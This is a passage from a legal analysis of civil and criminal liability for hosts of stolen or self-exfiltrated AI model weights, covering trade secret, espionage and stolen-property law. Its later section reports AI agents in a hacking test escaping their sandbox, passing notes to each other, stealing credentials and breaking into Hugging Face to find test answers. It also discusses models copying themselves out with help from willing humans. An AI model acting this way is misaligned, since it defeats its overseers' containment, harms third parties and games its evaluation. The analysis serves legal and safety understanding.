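The appeals court reasoned that it didn't matter whether Bunner knew where the program came from, because otherwise anyone who read about a famous leak and passed the information on could be liable. The trial judge had feared that this approach would encourage thieves to post secrets as quickly and widely as possible. The appeals court shared some of that concern, but noted that the original taker can still owe damages after publication.

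Weights can still be a trade secret after someone posts a link to them. The California Court of Appeal said that a posting might be so obscure or brief that the relevant people never learn the secret. If a repository removes a model after an hour and three downloads, the developer may well still have a trade secret. A terabyte of weights also spreads more slowly than a short program. But if the weights are widely shared, the cost of running a frontier model probably won't keep them secret, because the developer's competitors already have the chips.

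Stolen weights can spread into other models, as they did after the NovelAI leak of October 2022. NovelAI had made its image model by further training Stable Diffusion, an openly published model, on anime pictures. After the theft, hobbyists trained the leaked weights again and merged them with other models, which can be as simple as averaging the corresponding numbers. They shared the results under new names, often without mentioning NovelAI.

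An anonymous Hugging Face account called crackedNovelailLEAKmodel complained under one popular model that it and others contained NovelAI's stolen weights. *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出* (stopleakedmodel, 2023), posted under another model, warned that uploaders were responsible and that people who used the models might be too. These were accusations, and no court seems to have decided whether the weights were still secret by then.

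Under *Bunner*, someone who downloads weights after they have spread widely is not liable for misappropriation, even if the weights are labeled as stolen on the download page. Someone who downloads a merged model may also have no reason to know what is in it. The developer has to prove that the secret still existed at the relevant time, so the download date can decide the case. In *Bunner*, there was no evidence of when the defendant first posted the program. But the decision concerned a preliminary order under state law, and a federal court could take a stricter view.

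An early downloader remains liable for what it did while the weights were secret. Courts have sometimes also kept injunctions in place after a secret became public. *Trade Secrets in Indiana* (1998) describes a 1936 case in which a federal appeals court refused to release the company Shellmar from an injunction after a patent had revealed the secret, because Shellmar had behaved inequitably. Under the Restatement's more recent approach, which *Bunner* followed, an injunction after publication should normally only remove the wrongdoer's head start.

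### What a court can order

Section 1836, the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*, lets a court forbid actual or threatened misappropriation and require steps to protect the secret. A court could order the reseller to stop running the model, delete its copies and identify its broker. In exceptional circumstances, if a ban would be unfair, the court can let the host keep using the model in exchange for a royalty. A court might allow this for a hospital that had innocently built a diagnostic system on stolen weights, though it would hesitate if the model was dangerous.

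An injunction can also affect a host that has done nothing wrong. Under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction binds the defendant, the defendant's employees and agents, and anyone else who has actual notice of it and actively works with them. So a developer could sue a cloud company's customer, win an order and send it to the cloud company. The cloud company would then risk contempt of court if it knowingly helped the customer disobey.

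The developer can file a trade secret suit before it knows the customer's name. Microsoft also sued unnamed defendants, though under other laws, in December 2024. It alleged that ten people had sold access to its AI services using stolen credentials, and a federal court let it seize a website central to the operation.

Damages cover the developer's actual loss, plus any profit the host made that isn't already counted in that loss. Suppose the host made $4 million in profit from the model, including $1 million from customers who would otherwise have paid the developer. If the developer lost $1.5 million in profit on those customers, it could claim that amount plus the host's other $3 million, or $4.5 million in total. The court can instead award a reasonable royalty.

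If the reseller acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award extra damages of up to twice the original amount, for a total of up to $13.5 million in this example. It can also make the reseller pay the developer's legal fees.

Courts disagree about whether the developer can also claim what the host saved by not training its own model. In *Epic v. Tata* (2020), a case under Wisconsin law, a federal appeals court upheld $140 million on a similar theory. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), another federal appeals court threw out an award of about $285 million under the DTSA, because the secret had kept its value and an injunction already protected it. For a frontier model, these savings could be the largest item in the damages calculation.

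A court can order an owner that brings a trade secret claim in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that OpenAI sought about $1 million from xAI on this basis.

A developer has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence, and continuing misappropriation doesn't restart that period. Proskauer's *Cypress Semiconductor Corp. v. Superior Court* (2008) describes another Silvaco customer dispute, in which Silvaco wrote to Cypress in September 2003 telling it to stop using DynaSpice. The court treated the claim against Cypress as separate from the one against Circuit Semantics, with its own time limit. Seyfarth's *California court suggests trade secret owners must notify good faith acquirers* concludes that owners should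 tell innocent users about the theft.

### Seizure without warning

The DTSA also lets a court order the seizure of property without warning the other side, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The developer must show that an ordinary order wouldn't work because the other side would evade it, that immediate and irreparable harm would follow without a seizure, and that the other side would hide or destroy the material if warned. It must also describe what it wants seized and must not have publicised the request. The harm it would suffer without a seizure must substantially outweigh any harm to third parties.

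Two further conditions make it awkward to seize rented machines. The target must have used improper means to misappropriate the secret, or conspired to do so, and must also have actual possession of both the secret and the property to be seized. When a thief rents chips, the cloud company has physical possession of the server, but only the thief used improper means. The developer could argue that the thief possesses the stored files, if not the disks, but it would usually be simpler to get an ordinary injunction that the cloud company agrees to carry out.

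Congress included several protections for third parties. The seizure must be as narrow as possible and minimize disruption to their business, which matters if one server holds many customers' data. Federal officers carry it out without the developer taking part, and the court keeps the material offline. A hearing normally follows within seven days, and anyone the seizure harms can ask the court to end it sooner.

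The developer has to post security for damages from a wrongful or excessive seizure. A third party can sue over such a seizure, and the amount of the security doesn't limit what it can recover. It can recover lost profits and lost goodwill under the U.S. Code provision on counterfeit goods, which the DTSA borrows for these claims.

The UTSA has no equivalent seizure procedure. Its standard form lets a court reduce or refuse damages if the host materially changed its position before it had reason to know about the misappropriation and payment would be unfair. The DTSA has no such provision, so a host that innocently built a business on stolen weights may owe less under state law. The UTSA also displaces many other state civil claims based on the same misappropriation, while the DTSA leaves other remedies in place.

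### How the seven hosts would fare

The table assumes that a person stole or leaked the weights and that the weights were still secret when the host received them. Two of the hosts would be involved only if the model escaped on its own. For those two, the table shows what would happen if the lack of a human thief did not defeat the developer's claim.

| Host | Main issue | Likely result under the DTSA |
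|---|---|---|
| Unaware cloud | It has no reason to know and did not seek the weights | Not liable |
| Notified cloud | It knows, but renting out chips may not be acquisition or use | Probably not directly liable, though an order against its customer could bind it |
| Model repository | It may disclose the weights with each download | Not liable before it has reason to know; exposed afterwards unless Section 230 protects it |
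| Reseller | It bought the weights at a suspicious price and sells access to them | Liable if the price and circumstances gave it reason to know |
| Home user | The download was deliberate, and the post may have called the model leaked | Liable if there was reason to know, but seldom worth suing |
| Willing helper | It invited the model in and knows that the developer did not consent | Strong evidence of knowledge, but receiving the weights may not be use |
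| Hijacked firm | It received the weights without wanting them | Not liable merely because they are on its machines |

A willing helper's motives matter less than what the helper does. Someone who provides a server and otherwise leaves the model alone could claim to be as passive as a cloud company, but choosing to receive this particular model looks much more like acquisition. Asking the model to write software or earn money would be use, and sending a copy to a friend would be disclosure.

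The hijacked firm could also lose its protection if its engineers find the model, work out whose it is and use it for the firm's own business. The developer could then rely on the rule for secrets acquired by accident or mistake, and the firm would have trouble showing that it had changed its position before it learned whose model it was. Engineers who need to keep a copy as evidence should isolate it and avoid running it.

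## Criminal penalties for receiving stolen secrets or property

A civil suit is little threat to a host with no money, but a criminal conviction could still mean prison. The main federal crime is in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 (EEA), which uses the same definition of a trade secret as the DTSA. Laws against receiving stolen property are older and in some ways stricter, but they may not cover computer files.

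### Receiving a trade secret

Section 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes theft of trade secrets a crime. It also covers anyone who "receives, buys, or possesses" a secret knowing that someone stole it or obtained it without authorisation. Because possession is enough, a host that received the weights innocently could commit the crime later by keeping them after learning how they were obtained. In other respects, the crime is much narrower than the civil claim.

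The host has to know about the theft. Having reason to know isn't enough, although wilful blindness counts as knowledge. Courts disagree about whether a defendant must also know that the information is a trade secret. The Justice Department maintains that the defendant only has to know the information is proprietary, meaning that it belongs exclusively to someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Some judges have required the defendant to know that the information has the general features of a trade secret. The difference should rarely matter for weights, since anyone who knows that a closed model leaked also knows that its developer was keeping it private.

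Section 1832 also requires prosecutors to prove that the host intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner. That person can be the host, and nobody has to end up making money. Someone who gives a model a server only because they believe it deserves to be free therefore has a good defence.

Finally, the host must intend to injure the owner or know that the owner will suffer injury. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress meant this to cover a person who is practically certain of causing the owner "some disadvantage". A reseller that takes the developer's customers easily meets this test. A home user could argue that one more private copy makes no difference to the developer.

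A cloud provider that has checked a developer's letter reporting the theft knows that the weights are stolen, and it arguably possesses them. It could still argue that it intends only to collect its hosting fees. Knowing that a customer will profit from a secret isn't the same as intending that the customer profit, so prosecutors would probably need more evidence, such as an agreement to share the customer's revenue.

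Prosecutors have used section 1832 against someone who found a secret after other people had leaked it. In February 2004, parts of the source code for two versions of Microsoft Windows appeared on the internet. William Genovese, who ran a website in Connecticut, downloaded a copy and advertised it for sale, and an investigator working for Microsoft bought it for $20. Genovese argued that the law was too vague to apply to him, but the judge disagreed because Genovese clearly understood that the code wasn't generally known. He pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. Prosecutors had charged him with downloading and selling the code, which the section covers separately from receiving it. A reseller of stolen weights could face the same charge.

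A buyer can also be guilty of an attempt even if the weights turn out to be fake. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the government doesn't have to use a real secret in an undercover operation, because the crime of attempt depends on what the defendant believed. The FBI could therefore offer a suspected reseller a worthless file. It is less clear whether trading in weights that are already public would count. In 2002, another appeals court doubted that selling public information becomes a crime just because the seller misunderstands what a trade secret is.

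An engineer at a hijacked firm who finds the weights can safely report them, because the U.S. Code protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

### Benefit to a foreign government

Section 1831, on economic espionage, covers the same acts of receiving, buying and possessing. It applies if the host intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent that such a government controls. The benefit can be economic, strategic, tactical or reputational, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent to injure the owner. So a helper who gives stolen weights to a foreign army for free could be guilty of economic espionage without being guilty of trade secret theft under section 1832.

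A cloud company could meet section 1831's foreign-benefit requirement without intending to help a foreign government, because knowing that the offense will benefit one is enough. Suppose the developer's letter proves that a customer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. A company that keeps the customer's machines running then knows who will benefit, even if it only wants the customer's payments. It would have to argue that it doesn't possess the files in its customers' accounts.

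The table gives the maximum penalties for each count.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | 10 years | 15 years |
| Fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Fine for an organisation | $5 million, or three times the secret's value to it if that is more | $10 million, or three times the secret's value to it if that is more |

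For either crime, the court can exceed these fines and impose up to twice the gain or loss that the offence caused. For criminal fines, Congress specified that a secret's value to an organisation includes the research costs the organisation avoided, whereas civil courts disagree about whether a developer can recover those savings. If training an equivalent model would have cost the reseller $200 million, the maximum fine would be at least $600 million.

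The court must also order the defendant to compensate the victim. The government can confiscate property that the defendant gained from the crime or used to commit it, which could include the reseller's servers.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution closest to a theft of frontier weights is that of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied Google's files on AI chips and data-centre software to a personal cloud account. He uploaded more than two thousand pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer.

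In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had told investors about China's national AI policies and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but Chhabria found that the evidence didn't prove Ding intended or knew the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A Chinese company is not the Chinese state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes. A host that sells stolen weights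 to a private firm in China therefore doesn't commit economic espionage by that sale alone.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding has appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

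The case suggests that storing a secret can be enough for a conviction if the person plans to profit from it. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anybody, according to The Wire China. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence said in closing arguments that Ding never acted on any such plans. But Ding had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A reseller that had downloaded stolen weights and pitched a business around them, but hadn't yet opened it, would be in a similar position.

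The Ding case is much less useful for judging a cloud company's liability. Ding took the files himself, so the jury didn't have to decide what a recipient needs to know. Prosecutors had no reason to charge Google for hosting its own secrets. If Ding had used another company's cloud, that company would have been unaware of the theft and so would have lacked the knowledge that section 1832 requires.

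Most defendants in other cases have also received sentences far below the maximum. Anthony Levandowski, who took files on self-driving cars from Google, got 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024) reports that a former Apple engineer got 120 days for downloading a 25-page document about a car's circuit board. Chenguang Gong got a longer sentence, 46 months, for taking missile-detection technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. All three were insiders, and each pleaded guilty to one count. A judge might treat frontier weights more like the missile technology, especially if the model could help people build weapons.

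### Whether weights are stolen goods

The National Stolen Property Act of 1934 would be a bigger threat to hosts if it covered weights. Section 2315 of Title 18 punishes anyone who receives, possesses, conceals, stores or sells stolen goods worth at least $5,000 that have crossed a state or national border, if the person knows they are stolen. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to profit or knew the owner would be harmed, so the section could reach willing helpers and home users. Their best defence is that the statute covers only "goods, wares, or merchandise", securities and money, and a set of numbers is none of these.

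In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court reversed Paul Dowling's convictions under the National Stolen Property Act for shipping thousands of bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines. Dowling had no permission to use the copyrighted songs, but the government didn't claim that anyone had stolen the records or the materials used to make them. The Court reasoned that a copyright infringer doesn't take physical control of the copyright or deprive the owner of its use, and that the goods a defendant transports must be the same items that were stolen.

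*Dowling* left it open to argument whether copied files count as stolen goods. In *United States v. Riggs* (1990), a hacker had copied a telephone company's file about its emergency call system and sent it to Craig Neidorf, who published it in an electronic newsletter. A federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the charges, reasoning that a file accessible on a computer was as much a good as a printed one. The government dropped its case against Neidorf during trial, after the defence showed that the company sold much of the same information to the public for about $13. A conviction would have been a useful precedent for prosecuting repositories that host stolen weights.

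Later appeals court decisions favour the host. On his last day at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code for the bank's trading system to a server in Germany. He later downloaded the code at home and took a copy to a meeting with his new employer in Chicago. A federal appeals court in New York reversed his convictions in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). It held that the code wasn't a good because it was intangible when he took it, and that storing it on a physical device afterwards didn't change that.

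The court also reversed his conviction under the EEA, because section 1832 then covered only secrets related to products "produced for or placed in" commerce, and Goldman had never meant to sell its system. In December 2012, Congress amended the section to cover secrets related to any product or service that the owner uses or intends to use in commerce, so it no longer excludes a developer's unreleased model on this ground.

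The following year, in *United States v. Agrawal* (2013), the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, a trader at the French bank Société Générale. He had printed similar trading code at the office on thousands of sheets of the bank's paper and taken it home to New Jersey. The court distinguished the earlier case because Agrawal had taken the code on paper.

If other courts follow these decisions, weights that a thief sends over a network aren't stolen goods, even once they are stored on the host's disk. If an employee takes the developer's hard drive, the drive is a stolen good, and a host that knowingly stores it risks ten years in prison. The case of an employee who copies the weights onto a store-bought drive seems closer to Aleynikov. The developer suffers the same harm in all three cases, which is a good reason for prosecutors to prefer the EEA.

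### State and foreign law

State laws on stolen property often use broader definitions. After Aleynikov won his federal case, New York prosecuted him again under a law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. The state's highest court upheld his conviction in 2018 because the code had a physical form on the German server's disk. Another New York offence applies even more directly to hosts, since it covers a person who knowingly possesses an unlawful copy of computer data or a program, in any form, and intends to benefit themselves or someone other than the owner. The benefit doesn't have to be economic, but the original copying usually has to involve more than $2,500 in economic value.

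Section 496 of the California Penal Code, the state's main law on receiving stolen property, punishes anyone who buys or receives property knowing it was stolen, and anyone who knowingly helps to conceal it or withhold it from its owner. If the property is worth more than $950, the maximum sentence is three years in custody. Prosecutors could argue that section 496 covers model weights because another section of the code treats copying a trade secret without permission as theft. No court seems to have ruled on this argument.

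Section 496 also lets an injured person sue for three times their actual damages, plus legal fees, even if nobody has prosecuted the defendant. The law isn't limited to people who deal in stolen goods. In *Siry Investment v. Farkhondehpour* (2022), the Supreme Court of California allowed such a claim against business partners who had diverted money from a partnership.

Treble damages against the reseller that cost a developer $1.5 million in lost profit would be $4.5 million, the same as the ordinary DTSA award in that example. Section 496 would help the developer mainly if the host had made little other profit and the developer couldn't prove malice.

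However, California's trade secret act displaces other civil claims based on the same misappropriation. The *Silvaco* court held that Intel hadn't used Silvaco's source code. It also reasoned that nobody can steal information unless some law makes it property. If trade secret law is the only law that makes weights property, the developer probably can't recover treble damages under section 496. The act doesn't affect criminal prosecutions.

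Prosecutors have fewer options under English law. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student had obtained the proof of an exam paper, read it and intended to return it. The court held that the confidential information in it wasn't property that he could steal, and the crime of handling stolen goods depends on the same idea of property. Germany has made handling stolen data a separate crime since 2015, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. It covers anyone who obtains or passes on non-public data that someone else got through an unlawful act, if they intend to enrich or harm someone. Either intent is enough, so a helper who wanted only to hurt the developer could be guilty in Germany, whereas section 1832 requires American prosecutors to prove both an intended economic benefit and an intended or known injury.

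### Money from a stolen model

A host that earns money from stolen weights may commit further crimes when it spends or banks the money. In 2016 Congress made EEA offences a basis for federal racketeering charges, which also brought them under the money laundering laws. Section 1956 of Title 18 covers people who disguise the proceeds of such a crime or use them to promote more of it. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for the theft. Even a reseller that hid nothing could be covered if it used its subscribers' payments to rent more chips for the stolen model.

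Section 1957 is simpler. It forbids putting more than $10,000 through a bank while knowing that the money comes from crime, and the penalty is up to ten years in prison. At $2 an hour for each chip, sixteen H100s cost about $23,000 a month. If the notified cloud company knows that a customer is paying that bill with income from the stolen model, accepting one month's payment could be a crime. Section 1957 would not apply if the customer paid with clean money, such as savings or a bank loan, so prosecutors would have to trace the source of each payment.

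### The reseller, the home user and the willing helper

The reseller is the easiest of the three to convict if prosecutors can prove knowledge, because it intends to profit and must expect to take business from the developer. A suspiciously low price and staff messages about the model's origin are both evidence of knowledge. A reseller that was only reckless about the origin would probably lose a civil case but could escape conviction under section 1832.

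The case against a home user depends on what counts as an economic benefit. Someone who runs a leaked model for free avoids paying for a subscription, and a prosecutor could call that a gain. But that would strain a law that Congress wrote with commercial theft in mind, and the saving might be only $20 a month. The argument is much stronger if the user does paid freelance work with the model. New York's possession offence requires only a private benefit, but a prosecutor would still need a reason to pursue a single home user.

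A willing helper who takes a share of the money an escaped model earns by writing software has an economic motive and can no longer claim to have acted only on principle. An unpaid helper might still be guilty if they expect the model to make money for another person. Money for the model itself probably wouldn't count, because the law requires a benefit to "anyone other than the owner" and a model isn't a person. Prosecutors would also have to show that someone stole the weights or obtained them without authorisation, which is hard to do if the model copied itself.

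## When the model took itself and no human stole it

A host that takes in a self-exfiltrated model can argue that nobody stole the weights, so it received nothing wrongfully taken. Someone who buys weights from a thief can't make this argument. A person who receives a secret is usually liable only if somebody else did wrong first, and the statutes describe that wrong as the act of a person, which a model is not. The argument matters most to a willing helper, who knows where the weights came from and can't plead ignorance.

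The claim that a model isn't a person is hard to dispute. In federal statutes, the word "person" normally covers individuals, companies and similar organisations. American and British courts have refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler name his AI system as the inventor on a patent. Those cases were about patent law, but no court seems to have treated a model as a person for any other purpose. The rest of the argument depends on the wording of each law, and the laws are less uniform than it requires.

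### Trade secret claims

The DTSA's rule on acquisition, section 1839(5)(A), refers to a secret that "was acquired by improper means" and does not expressly require that a person used those means. If getting past a developer's controls counts as improper, the rule covers a helper who knows that the model did so.

A model that forges a login and disguises its outgoing traffic does what a human spy would do, and electronic espionage is one of the Act's examples of improper means. The host could reply that espionage requires intention, which the law attributes only to persons. It could add that software can't break the law, so the model's method falls under the Act's exclusion for "any other lawful means of acquisition." But in *DuPont v. Christopher*, the photographers who flew over the plant had broken no other law, and the court still called their method improper. The developer's reading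 seems better, though no court has tested it on a model.

The developer could also rely on the host's conduct rather than the model's. A host who rents a server, sends the model the server's address and opens a connection takes an active part in the acquisition, and a court could find the host's own methods improper.

The host is in a stronger position under section 1839(5)(B)(ii), which covers disclosure and use. Part of it requires the secret to have come "from or through a person", and a model is not a person. Another part doesn't mention a wrongdoer and covers secrets acquired in circumstances that create a duty of secrecy. Courts usually look for a relationship of trust before finding that duty, and a host with no connection to the developer has no such relationship.

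Section 1839(5)(B)(iii), the rule on accident or mistake, doesn't require a wrongdoer either. The host might argue that the escape was no accident because the model planned it. But that would be awkward to combine with the missing-person argument, which relies on the model having no intentions. If a model can't steal because it is only software, its escape looks like a malfunction of the developer's software, which is a kind of accident.

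Even so, the accident rule doesn't cover a host that only stores the weights, or one that materially changed its position before it had reason to know. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition also excuses the recipient if the owner's failure to take reasonable precautions caused the accident. The DTSA has no such exception, but a careless developer may have lost trade secret protection anyway.

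English law more readily protects confidential information that nobody stole. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), Lord Goff gave the example of an electric fan that blows an obviously confidential document out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up can owe a duty of confidence. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive is closer to the American rule on use, because its rule on recipients covers a secret obtained from "another person" who was using or disclosing it unlawfully.

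### Criminal charges

The crime of receiving a trade secret under section 1832 applies to information "stolen or appropriated, obtained, or converted without authorization". Here too, the wording doesn't specify who must have taken the information. A model that copies itself out does so without its developer's authorisation, so prosecutors could argue that the host possesses information obtained without authorisation. The defence would answer that only a person can steal or obtain anything. Judges resolve serious ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, so the defence's argument has a better chance in a criminal case than in a civil one.

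But section 1832 also punishes anyone who copies, downloads, replicates or transmits a trade secret without authorisation, and this offence doesn't require an earlier wrong. A helper who backs up the weights or moves them to a second server is copying them. The section separately covers concealing a secret, which might apply to a helper who hides the server from the developer. A helper who acts only on principle would still have the defence that they intended no economic benefit.

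Prosecutors might instead charge the host as an accomplice. Under section 2(a) of Title 18, a person who aids and abets a federal crime is punishable as if they had committed it. The government has to prove that someone, the principal offender, committed the crime, although it doesn't have to convict that person. A model can't be a principal offender, so a charge of aiding the model's own theft should fail.

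Section 2(b), the innocent agent rule, is meant for cases where whoever performs the act isn't guilty. It covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if that person or another performed it directly. For example, a smuggler who hides drugs in an unsuspecting traveller's suitcase can be guilty of importing them, although the traveller is not. The rule should work at least as well with software, since using a machine to steal doesn't excuse the thief.

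It is hard to prove that the host caused the copying. A person who orders a model to copy itself out has plainly caused it, but that is theft by a human, not self-exfiltration. A person who tells a model that a server is ready and urges it to leave might also have caused the copying, especially if the model had nowhere else to go. Someone who finds the model already running on a machine and lets it stay did not cause the copying, so prosecutors would have to rely on what that person did afterwards.

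### The Hugging Face intrusion

The closest real event occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out a task step by step with little supervision. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure what the models could do.

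Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran for that purpose. In May, agents began leaving each other notes on Artifactory, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

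On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of it. The company took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents escaped again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

The agents were looking for answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might store them. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among them. On 9 July an agent took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. The program served as a base for the attack. On 10 July another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

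On 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return their own passwords when they opened it. A second flaw let the agents run commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. A program on the hijacked workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for the agents' instructions.

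All this was unnecessary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct answers but believed that the grading software would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and made it public on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that internal datasets and credentials had been accessed, that there was no sign of tampering with public models, and that the company had told law enforcement. A later timeline, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files,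 and two of them matched credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI admitted its role the next day.

Neither company's account describes any model weights leaving OpenAI. The agents took credentials, code and test data, while the models kept running on OpenAI's computers and sent commands out from there. The intrusion was therefore not self-exfiltration, and no outside company hosted OpenAI's weights. Modal's customer resembled a hijacked firm, but its machine only relayed commands and ran the agents' code.

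OpenAI did tighten its control of the weights afterwards. By 23 July it had shut down the models related to the one mainly responsible and locked down their weights, which it later moved to restricted storage. The company had reason to worry about what else a model might reach, because on 19 July agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

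Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI with hacking and compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted its author, Robert Morris, but he released the worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI didn't intend its models to leave. Chan argues in a footnote to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters* that hacking is illegal only if a human defendant intentionally or knowingly enters a system without authorisation. That is slightly too narrow, since a company can also be a defendant, but its knowledge would still be hard to prove.

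Two civil suits try to get around this problem. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack. LASST says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to.

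LASST tries to connect the agents' acts to OpenAI by alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). That may be hard to prove. The staff who let the test continue in June knew that agents were misusing Artifactory, but the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness would also require that they believed a break-in elsewhere was highly probable and avoided finding out. A California court might use a looser test.

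LASST also has to show that it was entitled to sue, because Hugging Face, the obvious victim, is not a party. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST counts as its loss dozens of hours that its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California accepted that diverted staff time is sometimes enough. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, including by OpenAI's agents, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

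California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit in the same court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its testing. The complaint cites OpenAI's statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

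OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out. It has a point about the industry, since Chan cites 44 earlier incidents at AI companies catalogued by the research organisation METR, including one in which an Anthropic model escaped onto the open internet. But that is a weak answer to a nuisance claim, because a company can create a nuisance even if its competitors do the same. Neither case appears to have had a ruling by early December 2026.

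The state's nuisance claim concerns decisions that people at OpenAI made before the agents got out, so it doesn't depend on whether an agent can commit a wrong. A developer suing a willing helper could similarly build its case on the helper's decisions to supply a server, keep the model running or make copies.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by an AI, the section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The section doesn't create a claim, so LASST still has to prove that OpenAI broke some other law.

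The section covers anyone who modifies or uses a model, as well as its developers. A reseller that sells a stolen model's answers is using it, and so is a home user who asks it questions. Fine-tuning the model would count as modifying it, and compressing it probably would too. If the model harmed an outsider, none of these hosts could escape a California claim just by saying that the model acted on its own. A willing helper who gives the model work has also used it. A helper who supplies a server but never prompts the model might not have, although a claimant could argue that keeping the model running was the use the helper wanted.

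Much as in trade secret law, the question for a cloud company is whether hosting the model counts as using it, and the more natural reading is again that only the customer uses it. A hijacked firm has an even stronger argument that it isn't a user, because it never chose to host the model. Both would normally argue that they didn't know about the model or owed the victim no duty, and section 1714.46 doesn't affect those defences.

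It is less clear whether the section would defeat the missing-person argument when a developer sues a host. The developer could say that the host is blaming an autonomous AI for the loss of the weights, which the section forbids. The host could answer that it isn't raising a defence, because the developer has to prove improper means as part of its own case. The host also probably wasn't using the model when it escaped, whereas the developer was. The host seems to have the better argument. The section is also state law, so it can't change what a developer must prove under the DTSA.

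### When the customer is a model

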